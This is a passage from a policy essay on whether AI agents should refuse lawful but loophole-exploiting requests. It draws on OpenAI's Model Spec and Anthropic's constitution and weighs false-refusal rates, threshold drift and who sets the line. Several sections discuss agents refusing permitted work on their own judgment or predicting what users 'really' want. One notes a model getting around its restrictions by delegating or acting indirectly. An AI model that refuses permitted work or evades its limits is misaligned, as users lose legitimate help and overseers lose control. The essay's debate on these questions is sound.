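It is unclear how many of them a warning would deter. Investors in easement deals claimed more in deductions each year after the IRS had named the deals as tax avoidance. A warning may more easily deter people who stumble into a scheme because an agent suggested it. Warnings are not enough in the fertiliser store case, and an agent that declined to form the companies but drafted the six leases would have achieved very little.

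### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced a revision on 29 October 2026, OpenAI wrote that models need to go beyond the specific instructions they receive and understand what people intend. These intentions are mainly those of the user, the developer and OpenAI, not the legislature, so this is not a description of a purposive agent, though it could easily be mistaken for one. For example, if a man wanted two grants, an agent faithful to his intentions would split his firm to get them.

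Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar in substance to the old one. Users cannot override rules at the "root" level, and the revision puts more emphasis on breaking applicable laws as a reason for such rules. A scheme that courts would uphold breaks no applicable law. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the other rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

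In the earlier version, OpenAI (2025) stated that its models should obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer, partial answer. Its "red lines", which the revision left unchanged, include mass-casualty weapons, terrorism and mass surveillance.

The fertiliser dealer would have more trouble with these rules than the grant applicant. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm, one of the five values in the new Spec, includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. So an OpenAI model might refuse to help with the shed because of the danger, without interpreting the licensing law.

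OpenAI also warns against the guesswork that purposive refusal involves. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it describes the danger of a model that privately decides what a person "really" wants, or "what future society should choose", and so replaces human judgment with its own. The model may point out consequences that the user has overlooked, check whether he would stand by the request on reflection, and offer safer alternatives. But it should not treat its prediction of what he might eventually decide as a decision he has already made. An agent that enforces a patch before the legislature has passed it likewise treats a predicted decision as an actual one.

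The Spec does expect the model to follow the spirit of the limits placed on it. Mowshowitz notes a new provision that the model should not get around restrictions by delegating a task or acting indirectly. OpenAI evidently doesn't want its models to find loopholes in the Model Spec, but it has no general objection to their finding one for a customer. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and would not teach a model how to handle difficult cases, which include most loopholes.

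Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. It calls *Claude's Constitution* the final authority on its vision for Claude, although the document covers only mainline models, not some built for specialised uses. The version published in January 2026 asks Claude to consider how severe and reversible a harm would be and how many people it would affect. Claude is also meant to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best response to all of them. Under this approach, Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million would misuse them, because they are so dangerous, but can help with others even if most senders mean badly, because little is at stake. The arithmetic of the two filters follows the same reasoning.

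The constitution also comes closer than the Model Spec to endorsing refusal of lawful requests. Anthropic describes human conscience and professional culture as a backstop where the letter of the law would permit something morally catastrophic, and it wants that backstop to work in Claude's case too. Neither the grant split nor the wetland would meet this very high threshold. Claude would also be refusing on ordinary ethical grounds, so it would not need to claim that it was enforcing the legislature's real purpose. That is more candid, and probably safer, since most people can see that an explosion beside a housing estate is wrong without reading the licensing law.

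Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. The documents show what each developer is aiming for, but readers can't be sure what an agent will do with a particular request.

### Drift, small schemes and who decides

Vague thresholds tend to move. Since 2013, Parliament has extended the GAAR to national insurance contributions, the apprenticeship levy and the diverted profits tax, and has added penalties of up to 60 percent of the tax at stake. But it kept the wording of the double reasonableness test and voted publicly on each extension. By contrast, a new round of training can shift a model's threshold without anyone deciding to change it.

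If the narrow filter's false-refusal rate rose from 0.01 to 0.1 percent, a million requests would produce about 1,000 wrong refusals instead of 100, and few users would notice the change. Agents could also gradually refuse less, since a developer whose agents refuse a lot may lose customers to one whose agents don't. The remedy in both cases is to run the same test requests on every new version and publish the results.

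A harder problem is that many small schemes can add up to a grave one. Each split firm takes only $40,000, too little to trigger a refusal, but 2,500 of them would empty the $100 million fund. An agent could count the harm from everyone who might do the same, but this would rule out far too much, because almost any generous tax relief would be very expensive if everybody used it. The developer could instead count the actual requests and start refusing once there were too many. Then the agent would help the first 500 owners and refuse the next one, who had asked for the same thing. That is hard to reconcile with treating like cases alike. The threshold does not solve this problem, and its defenders should probably leave it to the agencies, which can pause payments to all applicants at once.

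The last objection is that developers choose the threshold. OpenAI used a version of this argument to defend its own approach in a March 2026 explanation of the Model Spec. It wrote that training models to pick which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society would leave the company judging moral questions on a very broad scale. A high threshold greatly reduces this power, because the company would be ruling on fertiliser stores rather than on every tax return. But the company still decides what counts as grave, and users of a rival's agent may get a different answer.

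U.S. lawmakers may not be able to decide for developers which lawful requests agents refuse. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that regulating the contents of documents like the Model Spec faces obstacles under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Legislatures could still pass anti-abuse rules that bind users. Developers could help by publishing how many lawful requests their agents refuse, and of what kinds. Legislators would then know which gaps in the law a private company was covering for them and could decide whether to close them.
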